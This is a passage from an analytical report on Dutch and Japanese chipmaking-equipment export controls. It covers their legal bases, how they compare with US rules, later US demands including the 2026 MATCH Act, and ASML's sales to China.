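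The Dutch and Japanese definitions of the gap-filling machine differed slightly until 2024. Both require gaps less than 25 nm wide and an insulator with a dielectric constant below 3.3. The Dutch entry adds that the gap must be at least as deep as it is wide. The Japanese entry instead required a depth of more than 50 nm, until METI replaced that condition with the Dutch one. Before that change, a machine that could fill only gaps 20 nm wide and 30 nm deep would have needed a Dutch licence but not a Japanese one.

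Officials working separately would be unlikely to both choose 685 °C. The deposition entries in the Dutch annex jump from d.12 to d.19, which also suggests a common source. Mayer Brown's *The Netherlands Publishes New Export Control Rules for Production Equipment for Semiconductors* (2023) notes that these codes do not appear in the European Union's own regulation. The Dutch probably picked their entries from a longer draft that several governments had seen.

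The published American rule cannot be the source of all three definitions, because the epitaxy and gap-filling machines are among the ten deposition items that CISTEC did not find on the American list. Either officials drafted the definitions together, or one government circulated a proposal in confidence. In either case, the two allies did not reach their lists through separate national assessments, although ministers' statements implied that they had. The shared wording is therefore good evidence that the governments coordinated. It is almost no evidence of coercion, because governments that agree freely also need common definitions, if only to keep one country's companies from taking the other's sales.

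### The legal basis in The Hague

In early 2023, Allen and Benson of CSIS expected the Dutch to rely on Article 4 of the European Union's dual-use regulation, which covers unlisted goods that may help make weapons of mass destruction or missiles to carry them. They reasoned that the Dutch cabinet could act under it without a vote in parliament or in the Council of the European Union, but ASML believed that parliament would have to pass new laws.

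The cabinet did avoid a vote, but through Article 9, the power to control unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights. (The order does cite an "article 4", but this belongs to the Dutch Strategic Goods Decree, which gives the minister the power that Article 9 allows.)

The weapons clause depends on what a buyer may do with the goods, so officials would have had to link particular exports to such weapons. Under Article 9, the minister could instead list a machine once and require a licence for every export of it. She could also cite a wider range of dangers, as she did in the explanatory note.

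Article 9 was the more convenient power, so the Dutch cabinet would have used it whether it believed in the controls or was yielding to pressure. The choice shows that the Dutch did not need to adopt the American argument about nuclear weapons and missiles, but not which argument, if any, convinced them.

### Japanese law and the 42 destinations

Japan controls exports under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, which requires a licence under Article 48 for goods and Article 25 for technology. Nakagawa and colleagues explain that the act leaves the general list of goods to a cabinet order and the technical details to a METI ordinance. The cabinet order already had a heading for chipmaking equipment, so METI only had to amend the ordinance. The amendment raised the number of controlled equipment categories from 10 to 33.

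Japan requires a licence for every destination, but some exporters can obtain a bulk licence, which covers many shipments. Companies with adequate internal controls can use a broad bulk licence for 42 destinations. According to CISTEC, these are the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement other than Russia and Japan, plus Taiwan and Singapore. Nishimura said that exports to the other 160 or so countries, including China, would need individual licences.

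His description was slightly too strict. Nakagawa and colleagues report that an exporter can also apply for a "specific" bulk licence to supply a Chinese customer with whom it has a continuing business relationship. The METI notice that accompanied the ordinance confirms this, and allows no bulk licence of any kind for the group of countries that includes North Korea.

These groups existed before the chip controls. The notice shows that METI added the new items to a row that already covered machines that write circuit patterns directly on the wafer. The same notice has a more lenient row for certain other chip-related goods, which lets companies use a broader bulk licence even for the group that includes China. METI therefore chose the stricter of two existing procedures. Although the rule named no target, METI knew that China would receive the less favourable treatment.

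### What the allies' laws could not do

Some of the American controls had no equivalent in Dutch or Japanese law. The CSIS study *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) compared the powers of the United States with those of several allies and found four main gaps.

No ally had a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, so none could control what factories abroad made with its technology. Japan had already run into this problem in 2019, when it tightened licensing for certain chemicals going to South Korea and Japanese companies moved production to their subsidiaries there, according to a World Bank analysis that Allen and Goldston cite. The move was legal but defeated the purpose of the control.

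The European Union and its members had no export-control list of foreign companies comparable to the American Entity List, which includes Huawei and the Chinese memory maker YMTC. To restrict specific companies, they would have had to use sanctions, which require unanimity. Japan had a list, but it covered companies connected with weapons of mass destruction. Allied controls on end use and services covered such weapons and certain military purposes, but not the production of advanced chips.

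Kevin Wolf, a former US assistant secretary of commerce, told a Senate committee in February 2023 that the deal with the allies would not restrict Dutch or Japanese citizens from helping advanced Chinese fabs, add controls on named companies, or specifically address the production of chipmaking equipment inside China. Dutch and Japanese companies, he said, could therefore keep supplying goods and services that their American competitors could not. The published rules matched his description.

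Allen and Goldston concluded that gaps in the law could not fully explain why the Netherlands and Japan did less than the United States. Both governments used powers they already had when they acted in 2023, so they could have added machines to their control lists earlier.

The rules also differ in how they treat services. The Dutch and Japanese governments could require licences for services that support weapons of mass destruction, and American law had traditionally restricted "US persons" in much the same way. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security took the novel view that helping to make advanced chips in China "could involve" support for such weapons. The Dutch and Japanese governments did not interpret their powers so broadly. Perhaps their officials found the link too weak, or feared that a court would. They may also have wanted ASML's and Nikon's engineers to keep doing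 such work.

Some of these rules have since changed. Allen and Goldston note that Japan added 42 entities to its end-user list in January 2025. The same month, METI proposed to revise its controls on unlisted goods that could help make conventional weapons, and to act against diversion through trusted countries. A guide to Japan's chip controls by the company TIMEWELL describes a 2025 overhaul of the controls on unlisted goods. TIMEWELL had found no newly issued amendment to the chip rules by 6 November 2026, though a further proposal had opened for comment in October. These changes narrow the gap, but a control aimed at weapons still differs from the American control on advanced fabs. The Dutch updates that Allen and Goldston describe, up to January 2025, mostly added goods to the list without changing the kinds of control.

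### Which differences are evidence of a choice

At least in the Dutch case, the absence of China's name from the rules may reflect legal limits more than independence from Washington. European export controls apply to goods, and German officials told CSIS that a country-specific restriction would require sanctions. The founding document of the Wassenaar Arrangement also rules out measures "directed against any state or group of states". A difference from the American rules is evidence of a government's will only if the government could have done otherwise, so the lack of a Dutch entity list or a Dutch foreign direct product rule is also weak evidence of independence.

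The Dutch rules include an overlay threshold of 1.50 nm, which exempts older immersion machines. No law required this threshold, and Japan left it out. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had recommended a presumption of denial for immersion machines without any such exception. The exemption was a deliberate choice, and the Netherlands had the most to gain from it.

This is strong evidence that the Dutch government could influence the terms, which weakens the claim that it simply accepted what the United States wanted. It is less clear whether it spared the older machines because it thought them less dangerous or because ASML wanted to sell them. If the reason was security, similar Japanese machines should have been spared too, but Tokyo made no exception in 2023. When METI added an overlay limit of 2.4 nm the following year, it cited other countries' controls and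 the need for a "level playing field". METI was considering competition as well as danger, and the Dutch may have done the same. The most natural reading is that the Dutch struck a bargain, accepting a control on ASML's best immersion machines and keeping the trade in the rest.

The Netherlands and Japan consented to the 2023 understanding as part of a bargain, and their consent was limited to its terms. Neither government agreed to restrict its own engineers or to treat every advanced Chinese fab as off limits, so the United States could not later claim that the understanding had already settled those matters.

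Similarities between the rules are harder to interpret than differences, because a shared view of the threat and simple copying would produce the same text. Documents from before the American rule help more. Allen and Goldston quote an internal Dutch defence ministry memo from October 2020, two years before that rule. The memo concluded that further exports of advanced chip technology would make it more likely that a NATO member would one day face advanced weapons. But it also stressed that the United States, the country's "most important strategic security partner", had made an emphatic appeal to keep EUV technology from China.

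Licensing policy could be the best evidence, because the law left both governments free to choose it. CSIS noted in early 2023 that the Dutch cabinet could lawfully adopt a presumption of denial. Schreinemacher promised to judge each case separately, and Nishimura said that the Japanese measure was not an embargo and that METI might approve sales with no risk of military use. According to Allen and Goldston, Reuters reported in July 2023 that Japan would not apply a presumption of denial. Both allies therefore formally kept the power to approve sales that the United States would refuse. But a Dutch minister could also instruct officials to refuse nearly every Chinese application without publishing the change or altering the text of the rule.

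## How the allies answered later American demands, 2023 to 2026

The Dutch government promised in 2023 to judge each licence application on its merits. Within four months of its order taking effect, it had withdrawn part of a licence it had granted. The United States has since made further demands, and the allies' answers help show whether they could refuse. An ally that agrees may be convinced or may have no choice, so refusals are the most informative cases.

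| Date | American step | Allied answer |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | A rule that covers ASML's older immersion machines if they are going to advanced Chinese fabs | A Dutch licence requirement for the same machines, September 2024 |
| Late 2023 | A reported request to stop shipments that the Dutch had licensed | The Netherlands withdraws part of the licence |
| July 2024 | A reported threat to use the foreign direct product rule, partly over servicing | No general ban on servicing in either country |
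| December 2024 | The foreign direct product rule extended to equipment, with the Netherlands and Japan exempt | Japan lists 42 more companies and organisations in January 2025; the Netherlands adds inspection equipment from April |
| April 2026 | The MATCH Act, a bill that would require allies to match American controls | Open Dutch opposition, with support from other European governments |

### The older immersion machines

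On 17 October 2023, less than seven weeks after the Dutch order took effect, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a revision of its equipment rules. It added lithography machines to the American list and set the overlay limit at 2.40 nm, compared with the Dutch limit of 1.50 nm. ASML's NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, the immersion machines that the Dutch government had left uncontrolled, fell between the two limits.

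Listing these machines would have achieved little while the 25 percent de minimis threshold applied, so the Bureau removed the threshold for machines in this range that were going to an advanced Chinese fab. Under the new rule, a €60 million Dutch machine containing €1 million of controlled American parts, less than 2 percent of its price, needed an American licence.

The Bureau made an exception for machines from a country that had put them on its own control list. Japan's list already covered every immersion machine, so Nikon's stayed under Japanese licensing. The Dutch list did not, so from 17 November ASML needed US permission. The United States had taken back part of the exemption for older machines, which was the clearest sign that the Dutch had bargained successfully in 2023, and it did not need Dutch agreement to do so. The January 2023 understanding is secret, so outsiders cannot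 tell whether the United States broke a promise.

The Dutch government responded almost eleven months later. On 6 September 2024 its new trade minister, Reinette Klever, announced a licence requirement for the same machines, starting the next day. She said that technological progress had increased the security risks of exporting them, especially in the current geopolitical situation. ASML, which would now apply for these licences in The Hague instead of Washington, described the order as a technical change that would not affect its financial outlook.

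ASML's description fits the timing better than Klever's. If the Dutch government had acted mainly on its own judgment of the danger, it could have listed the machines in 2023, when it chose the overlay limit. By September 2024 the United States already controlled the most sensitive sales, and the Netherlands could change little except who decided on them. The order is therefore weak evidence that the government was convinced of the danger.

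Some evidence supports Klever. In late August 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with a 7 nm chip made by SMIC, which had no EUV machines. This proved that a Chinese fab could reach 7 nm with immersion equipment, and it came after the Dutch had fixed their list. The Dutch requirement was also broader than the American one, since it applied to every fab outside the European Union, whatever the fab produced. But Dutch law had no end-use control aimed at advanced fabs, so a broad requirement was the only kind the minister could easily adopt.

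### A licence withdrawn

The Dutch government had required licences for the newer immersion machines since September 2023, but had allowed ASML to ship some until the end of that year. On 1 January 2024, ASML announced that the government had recently withdrawn part of a licence for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, which affected a small number of customers in China. Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Biden administration had asked ASML to cancel some of the shipments.

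The company's announcement confirms the withdrawal, but only the unnamed sources reported the American request. If the sources were right, the case resembles that of the EUV machine in 2019. In both cases, Dutch officials approved a sale, the Americans objected, and the machine was not shipped. The officials already knew the buyer and the technology when they gave their approval. They may have learned something new about the customers before the withdrawal, but the government did not publish such a reason.

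Little was lost by giving way, since only a few machines were involved and the licence was close to expiring. The episode still matters for case-by-case licensing, because the power to approve a sale that the United States would refuse is worth less if an American objection can reverse the approval.

### The reported threat of 2024

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that American officials had told allies they were considering using the foreign direct product rule if companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest equipment maker, continued to give China access to advanced technology. One American aim was to limit the servicing of machines that Chinese fabs already owned.

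Nobody has described a specific American threat to Tokyo during the talks of 2022 and 2023. Eighteen months later, a report described one against both Japan and the Netherlands. That report does not show what American officials said in the earlier talks, but it makes it harder to believe that they would never have put such pressure on Japan.

Lithography machines need regular maintenance, spare parts and software updates. A ban on servicing would therefore gradually make a fab's existing machines unusable, which a ban on new sales does not do. The Dutch order of 2023 gave officials some control over maintenance because it covered software and technology needed to use the listed machines, but neither ally adopted a general ban on servicing.

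The best evidence that the allies did not ban servicing is that American advocates were still demanding a ban in 2026. The *MATCH Act Primer* (2026), from the Vandenberg Coalition, an American advocacy group, complains that China has imported hundreds of Dutch immersion machines and that ASML still services them constantly. The allies had therefore refused something that mattered to Washington, despite a reported threat, and still kept their exemption from the American rule that followed. This is the strongest sign from 2023 to 2025 that they could refuse American demands.

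### An exemption for aligned countries

The United States carried out a version of the threat on 2 December 2024. The Bureau extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment but exempted equipment exported from 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. It also added 140 companies and organisations to the Entity List.

Under the exemption, a country with satisfactory controls could keep making its own licensing decisions, while the United States would make them for the others. Van Gerven had described the Dutch choice in nearly these terms in March 2023, though he could not quote anyone who had presented it to the Dutch. By the end of 2024 it was published American policy, which supports his reading of what the United States was prepared to do but does not prove that Dutch ministers faced the same choice in January 2023.

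Comparable controls can't have been the only test for an exemption. The 33 exempt countries included Iceland, which has almost no chip equipment industry, and Germany, which adopted some national controls on new technologies in 2024 but not a long list of machines like Japan's. Germany matters mainly for components, because Zeiss makes the optics in ASML's machines and Trumpf makes lasers for them. In March 2024 Bloomberg reported that American officials were pressing Germany, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan to tighten their rules.

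South Korea was not exempt, so its equipment makers came under the American rule. It was also exposed because its two large memory companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, own fabs in China that need American permission to receive equipment. The United States gave them open-ended permission in 2023, then withdrew it, effective at the end of 2025, and moved to annual approvals. South Korea had declined to copy the Dutch and Japanese lists but was still subject to American control. Its experience suggests what refusal might have meant for the Netherlands and Japan. The comparison is imperfect because the United States needed Dutch and Japanese lithography far more than it needed South Korean equipment, which gave The Hague and Tokyo more to bargain with.

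On 15 January 2025 Klever announced that the Netherlands would also require a licence for certain measuring and inspection equipment from 1 April. ASML had pointed out in December that much would depend on whether the Dutch government assessed particular Chinese fabs the same way the United States had. The Netherlands still had no equivalent of the Entity List, so its assessments would show up mostly in individual licensing decisions, which are not public.

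### American chips for China

The United States then changed the policy that the allies had joined. During 2025 the Trump administration began to relax the limits on advanced chips. After stopping sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to stay within the earlier limits, in April, it agreed in August to license them in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the US government. In January 2026 the Bureau replaced its presumption of denial for chips of this class with case-by-case review.

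The H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score under the 2022 rule of:

989 × 16 = 15,824

The original threshold was 4,800, so the United States was willing to sell China chips more than three times as powerful as those it had restricted on military grounds, while still asking its allies to stop China from getting the means to make such chips.

Selling chips to China while withholding lithography machines can be a consistent policy. The United States can stop future chip shipments if it changes its mind, whereas a lithography machine lets a fab make chips for many years. The policy may therefore keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers. But it is a strategy for preserving an American lead, not for keeping advanced technology out of weapons, which was the reason The Hague and Tokyo had given for their controls.

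The allies' earlier consent concerned their own equipment rules, so the change in American policy doesn't undo it. But the change weakens any claim that they also consented to the current American policy. It also gave them a reasonable objection to further sacrifices, because American chip companies were regaining access to China while Congress prepared to reduce ASML's access even more.

### What the MATCH Act would do

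Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) in the House of Representatives on 2 April 2026 with ten co-sponsors from both parties. Senators Ricketts, Kim, Risch and Schumer introduced a Senate version, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), on 13 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced Baumgartner's bill nine days later, according to the American Institute of Physics' legislative tracker, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026).

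Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes a bill that would prohibit exports of DUV lithography systems to all of China, whereas existing American rules mostly depend on what a fab produces. The bill would restrict five Chinese chip companies by statute, so the Department of Commerce could not lift the restrictions by itself. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls before the United States applied the foreign direct product rule to their companies.

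The bill would also stop ASML from servicing machines it has already sold to Chinese customers (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). Congress would thus impose the measure that the allies declined to adopt in 2024. It would affect purchases that were lawful under Dutch and American law at the time.

Accounts differ on what an ally must do within the 150 days. The Vandenberg Coalition writes that allied countries must implement matching controls. *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, a press release from the office of Rep. Goodlander, a co-sponsor, describes a standard that is much easier to meet: the Department of Commerce would act alone if allies "cannot demonstrate progress" by the deadline.

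The events of 2023 show how much the difference could matter. If a 150-day period had begun with the understanding of 27 January, it would have ended on 26 June. By then Japan had issued its rules, but they were not yet in force. Schreinemacher had signed the Dutch order on 23 June but had not published it. Both governments could have demonstrated progress, but neither would have had controls in force. They had also agreed in principle before this period would have begun, whereas the MATCH Act's deadline would start whether or not an ally had agreed to anything.

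The sponsors present the bill as a matter of fairness as well as security. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, Ricketts argues that American equipment rules are stricter than those of close allies and that this "puts American companies last". Kim says that the bill reinforces diplomacy. Both points have some merit. American companies face controls on end use and on the work of their staff that Dutch and Japanese companies do not, and a deadline can help negotiators who have talked for years. But diplomacy between allies is weak when one side has announced what it will do if the other declines.

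The argument that the allies have left a gap also needs qualifying, because the Netherlands has required licences for the NXT:1970i and every later immersion model since September 2024. ASML ships these machines to China only when a Dutch official has approved the sale. The disagreement in 2026 is therefore more about how Dutch officials use their control list than about what it omits. The bill would replace their judgment with a nationwide ban, removing the power to decide case by case that the Netherlands had kept in 2023 and had tried to recover from Washington in 2024.

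### The Dutch campaign against the bill

Members of the Dutch cabinet visited Washington twice in the first months after the bill appeared. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma made the second visit, in June. As a member of parliament in December 2022, he had questioned the cabinet about its talks on chip exports. As minister, he had to defend the controls that resulted from those talks and prevent stricter ones.

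Sjoerdsma said that export control "works best when countries cooperate out of conviction", according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). He added that the existing cooperation did not rely on coercion, but that the bill seemed to suggest coercion. This is the plainest statement by a Dutch minister that the earlier controls were voluntary. It also served his argument by making the bill look like a break with a successful method. He had not been in the cabinet in 2023, and Schoof, who led a later cabinet, had acknowledged strong American pressure. Sjoerdsma's statement shows how the Dutch government wanted the earlier agreement to be understood in 2026, but adds little about how the agreement came about.

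During the same visit, on 23 June, he signed a declaration bringing the Netherlands into Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to coordinate chip and AI supply chains and reduce dependence on China. The United States had launched it in December 2025, with Japan and South Korea among its members. The Netherlands had attended the launch but did not sign. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, reports that the government had wanted to move together with its European partners, and the European Commission joined the same day as the Netherlands.

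The Dutch government joined one American project while opposing another, which suggests that it could distinguish between them. It waited six months before signing and chose which countries to sign with. But the cabinet also hoped that appearing to be a reliable partner would persuade Congress that the restrictions on ASML were sufficient. Because it signed partly for that reason, the signature is not a clear example of agreement without pressure.

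Days before the visit, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had accused ASML of evading the restrictions, saying that one of its most advanced machines had reached China. ASML denied it, and Gore-Langton notes that the accusers had published no evidence. If the charge were true, it would support the American case for stricter enforcement, but it would be a poor argument for a ban on servicing older machines that China had bought legally.

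The Dutch position hardened in November, as the bill came closer to a vote. The government told Politico that the bill's reach over ASML's sales was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) gives sovereignty and economic risk as the grounds. The Dutch had a clear economic interest, since ASML expected China to provide about a fifth of its sales that year.

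On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went "far, far too far". Quell, who took the remarks from the broadcaster NOS, adds that the cabinet was preparing for the bill to pass. Even if he refused to endorse the American measure, Sjoerdsma could not promise that ASML would escape it.

### Support from other European governments

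Schreinemacher had not wanted the European Union to negotiate for the Netherlands, but her successors asked Brussels for help. European trade ministers met on 30 November 2026, and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, joined them by video. The public summary in the Council of the EU's *Foreign Affairs Council (Trade)* (2026) refers only to transatlantic trade cooperation in general. According to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a summary by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Politico reported that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden had backed the Dutch.

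Maroš Šefčovič, the European trade commissioner, raised concerns about the bill after the meeting. He said controls among allies must be "agreed, not imposed", according to The Star's *EU backs Netherlands in fight over US curbs on ASML's China business* (2026). He also defended the European controls as effective and insisted that there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). The claim about leakage is hard to check from outside. It also addresses only part of the American complaint, because Congress wants to stop many of the sales that ASML makes legally under Dutch licences.

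Šefčovič stated a principle about consent that Dutch ministers had mostly avoided spelling out in 2023. Earlier conduct on all sides fits it poorly. The United States imposed its October 2022 rule before the allies agreed, and its October 2023 rule covered Dutch machines without a supporting Dutch rule. European governments did not mount a comparable joint campaign at the time. They may have found the earlier measures tolerable, or may have learned from them since.

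On 2 December Rob Jetten, the Dutch prime minister, called the bill "extremely unwise", unilateral and "extra-jurisdictional", according to Reuters' *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China ‘extremely unwise’* (2026). He spoke in Paris beside President Emmanuel Macron, who said, without naming the United States, that Europe must show solidarity when a member state is under economic pressure. Jetten planned to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 meeting in Miami.

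In Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026), a report from the Dutch news agency ANP, Jetten argues that existing agreements are enough to meet concerns about exports of advanced technology. He did not offer to loosen the Dutch controls in protest. His government thus used the 2023 rules as its defence against harsher ones, which gives it a reason besides security to keep them. Their survival since 2023 is therefore weaker evidence that the Dutch believe in the controls. American pressure has not eased, so it is not yet possible to tell whether the Dutch would keep them without it.

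### The pipeline dispute of 1982

The United States had tried before to control exports from the Netherlands and other European states. After the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan restricted exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 he extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies using American technology under licence. One purpose was to obstruct a pipeline that would carry Soviet gas to Western Europe.

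The case that tested this in the Netherlands concerned Sensor, a Dutch company with an American parent. Sensor had agreed to supply a French buyer with 2,400 strings of geophones, which detect vibrations in the ground, for delivery to the Soviet Union, but it refused to deliver them because of the American ban. On 17 September 1982 the president of the district court in The Hague ordered it to honour the contract.

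The judge considered whether international law allowed the United States to regulate a Dutch company. American ownership was not enough, because Sensor had been founded under Dutch law and had its seat in the Netherlands. A state may sometimes act against conduct abroad that threatens its security or has direct effects on its territory, but the judge did not think the sale of geophones to the Soviet Union qualified. The American ban therefore did not excuse Sensor from delivering.

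The British and French governments also ordered companies to fulfil their contracts. The United States responded by cutting some of the companies off from American goods and technology. Reagan lifted the ban in November, five months after extending it, while the allies agreed to study common limits on trade with the Soviet bloc.

The episode shows that European governments could defy an American export ban and see it withdrawn. They acted together, their companies had firm contracts, and their energy supply depended on the outcome. The precedent is less reassuring for ASML, because a Dutch judge can order it to deliver an EUV machine but cannot order an American supplier to provide the laser. ASML could therefore win in a Dutch court and still be unable to build its most valuable product.

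### Japan's quieter position

Japanese companies stand to lose a lot from the MATCH Act. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese digest of foreign reports, names Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon as facing the same pressure as ASML. Yet the ministers who spoke against the bill in the reports of November and early December 2026 were European, and Tokyo's position remained much less visible than The Hague's.

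Japan's silence on the bill could reflect agreement, private lobbying or caution. Japan already required export licences for all immersion machines, so Nikon would lose less from a DUV ban than ASML would. Tokyo Electron, which mainly makes other kinds of equipment, is more exposed to the limits on servicing and on sales to particular Chinese companies. Japan was also an early member of Pax Silica. These facts don't show whether the Japanese government wanted the bill to pass.

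Japan has faced anger from the US Congress over exports before. Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. The Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the controls. The sales broke the export rules of Cocom, a Cold War group to which Japan belonged. When they became public in 1987, the chairman and the president of the parent company, Toshiba, resigned, and members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol. Japan increased the penalties in its export law that year. In 1988, Congress barred imports from Toshiba Machine and US government purchases of most Toshiba products, both for three years.

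Toshiba Machine deceived its own government and broke a rule that Japan had accepted. A company that services a Chinese fab with METI's permission does neither, so the MATCH Act would go further than the 1988 sanctions by penalising trade that the exporter's government considers lawful. The Toshiba case still gives Japanese officials reason to take a threat from Congress seriously and to prefer settling it privately.

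### The attempt to use the defence act

As of 5 December 2026, the full Congress had not passed the MATCH Act. Its supporters were trying to attach it to the defence authorisation act for the 2027 budget year. Congress passes one every year, so a member who objected only to the export provisions would have to vote against the whole act to stop them. ANP expected a vote in mid-December and saw almost no chance of defeat as long as the two remained linked.

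The MATCH Act and the defence act might not remain linked, since negotiators can drop a provision before the final vote. In December 2025 they dropped the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones for advanced chips, although the Senate had included it in its version of the defence act. This explains why the Dutch were still lobbying so late. Their parliament warned American lawmakers in a letter that the MATCH Act could undermine the technological advantage it was meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Two days later the same outlet reported, in *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026), that Jetten would appeal to Congress directly.

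葉 cites a senior European official as saying that the White House described the bill to the European Union as an initiative of Congress alone. The remark is third-hand, and a president who wanted a concession could have reason to blame legislators. If the remark is accurate, though, the Dutch were opposing a bill that the administration had not adopted as policy, whereas in 2023 they would have been refusing the president and his national security adviser.

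### Why refusal was easier in 2026

The simplest interpretation of the Dutch campaign is that the Netherlands could have refused American demands in 2023, as it could in 2026. It had the same monopoly on EUV machines and the same alliance with the United States in both years. Schreinemacher had argued in 2022 that the Americans needed the Dutch too, and the Dutch refusal to ban servicing suggests she was right.

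But the Dutch were answering a larger request than in 2023. That year, the United States accepted a rule that exempted ASML's older immersion machines and let Dutch officials decide on the rest. The MATCH Act would remove nearly all of that leeway, including for the maintenance of machines already in China. Dutch opposition to the act therefore does not show whether the Dutch thought the 2023 controls were fair or just not worth a dispute.

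The penalty for refusing had changed as well. According to Baazil and Koc, the Americans threatened in 2019 to cut off parts that ASML needed for EUV machines, which would have cost far more than the disputed sale. Under the MATCH Act, if an ally does nothing for 150 days, the American controls apply instead. ASML would lose about the same sales either way. The Dutch government would gain little by complying except the right to administer a ban it opposed, and it would have to defend that ban in parliament. It would therefore have less to lose by refusing openly than it did when cooperation could still save part of the trade.

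The Netherlands had also faced no consequences yet for its refusal. Speeches and letters before a vote are attempts to change the terms, as Schreinemacher's interviews were in late 2022. She announced new controls less than four months after the first interview. If Congress passes the bill, the Dutch government can write a matching rule before the deadline or leave the United States to impose its own, and that choice will be better evidence of its position than the speeches and letters.

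## What alignment cost the companies, and whom it favoured

On 8 March 2023, the day Schreinemacher announced that Dutch controls were coming, ASML told investors that it expected no material effect on its results for that year or on its longer-term scenarios. ASML's *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023) gives three reasons: the controls would cover only the most advanced immersion machines, less advanced ones served makers of older chips well, and the company based its long-term scenarios mainly on world demand, not on where customers built their fabs.

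Three months earlier, ASML's chief executive had complained that the company had "already sacrificed". Companies have an incentive to emphasise their burden to politicians and play it down to shareholders. The statement to shareholders is more credible, because a listed company can be liable for misleading them and later sales were consistent with it.

### ASML's sales to China

| Year | Total sales | Sales to China | China's share |
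|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €21.2 billion | about €2.9 billion | 14% |
| 2023 | €27.6 billion | €7.3 billion | 26% |
| 2024 | €28.3 billion | €10.2 billion | 36% |
| 2025 | €32.7 billion | €9.5 billion | 29% |
| 2026 (forecast) | €34–39 billion | about €7–8 billion | about 20% |

The figures for 2023 to 2025 come from the country breakdown of sales in ASML's annual accounts (ASML, 2025). The 2022 figure for China is less certain. Voronoi, a data graphics site, puts sales to China in 2024 at 250 percent above those in 2022, which implies about €2.9 billion for 2022. That fits the 14 percent share implied by TechNode (2024).

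The 20 percent for 2026 is ASML's own expectation from October, as Zhang (2026) reported in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*. The euro amount is that share of the sales range given in *Financial performance*, part of ASML's 2025 annual report. China's share in the third quarter of 2026 was 23 percent, according to 凤凰网's *23%营收来自中国！阿斯麦反对DUV禁令* (2026).

Press reports often give higher shares. China accounted for 33 percent of ASML's machine sales in 2025, as CGTN (2026) reported, but 29 percent of its total sales, which include servicing and upgrades. IO+ gave the 33 percent as China's share of all revenue. Pascoe (2026), in *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%*, wrote that ASML earns around half its revenue in China, but the company's accounts contradict this.

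### Why Chinese purchases rose

ASML's sales to China more than tripled in the two years after the American rule, rising most steeply just as the Dutch order took effect. According to Caixin Global (2026), China's share of ASML's revenue rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third.

China's share of ASML's sales was high partly because ASML had many old orders to fill. In January 2023 its unfilled orders stood at €40.4 billion, 67 percent more than a year earlier, according to Insider Monkey's *ASML Holding N.V. (NASDAQ:ASML) Q4 2022 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023). TrendForce reports that ASML had delivered less than half of what customers ordered over the previous few years, in China as elsewhere. In an interview in Shanghai Municipal Government's *China crucial to ASML's global growth, executive says* (2025), Shen Bo, the president of ASML China, called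 this backlog the main reason for the high share. The backlog explains when ASML delivered the machines, but Chinese fabs may have ordered so many because they feared controls.

There is some evidence of stockpiling. IO+ reports that CXMT and YMTC, two Chinese makers of memory chips, have bought enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. ASML had planned to ship about 375 DUV machines in 2023, around a quarter of them (about 94) immersion machines, but its accounts for that year show sales of 125 immersion machines. Although the accounts do not identify the buyers, and a machine shipped in one year can count as a sale in the next, the excess is consistent with a rush to buy before the deadline.

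Chinese fabs also had ordinary reasons to buy. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, told Reuters (2024) that China needed many older chips for its electric vehicles and solar industry. The Chinese government was also supporting new fabs.

The Dutch timetable made stockpiling easier. Buyers had almost six months between Schreinemacher's letter and the start of the licence requirement, and ASML could ship some of the newer machines until the end of the year. The United States had put its equipment controls into force on the day it filed them, to prevent such stockpiling. The Dutch government would have had reason to move faster if it had seen every additional machine as an urgent danger. But new rules take time to draft, and a minister who wanted to control the technology without ruining existing contracts would have chosen much the same timetable.

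### Estimating the loss

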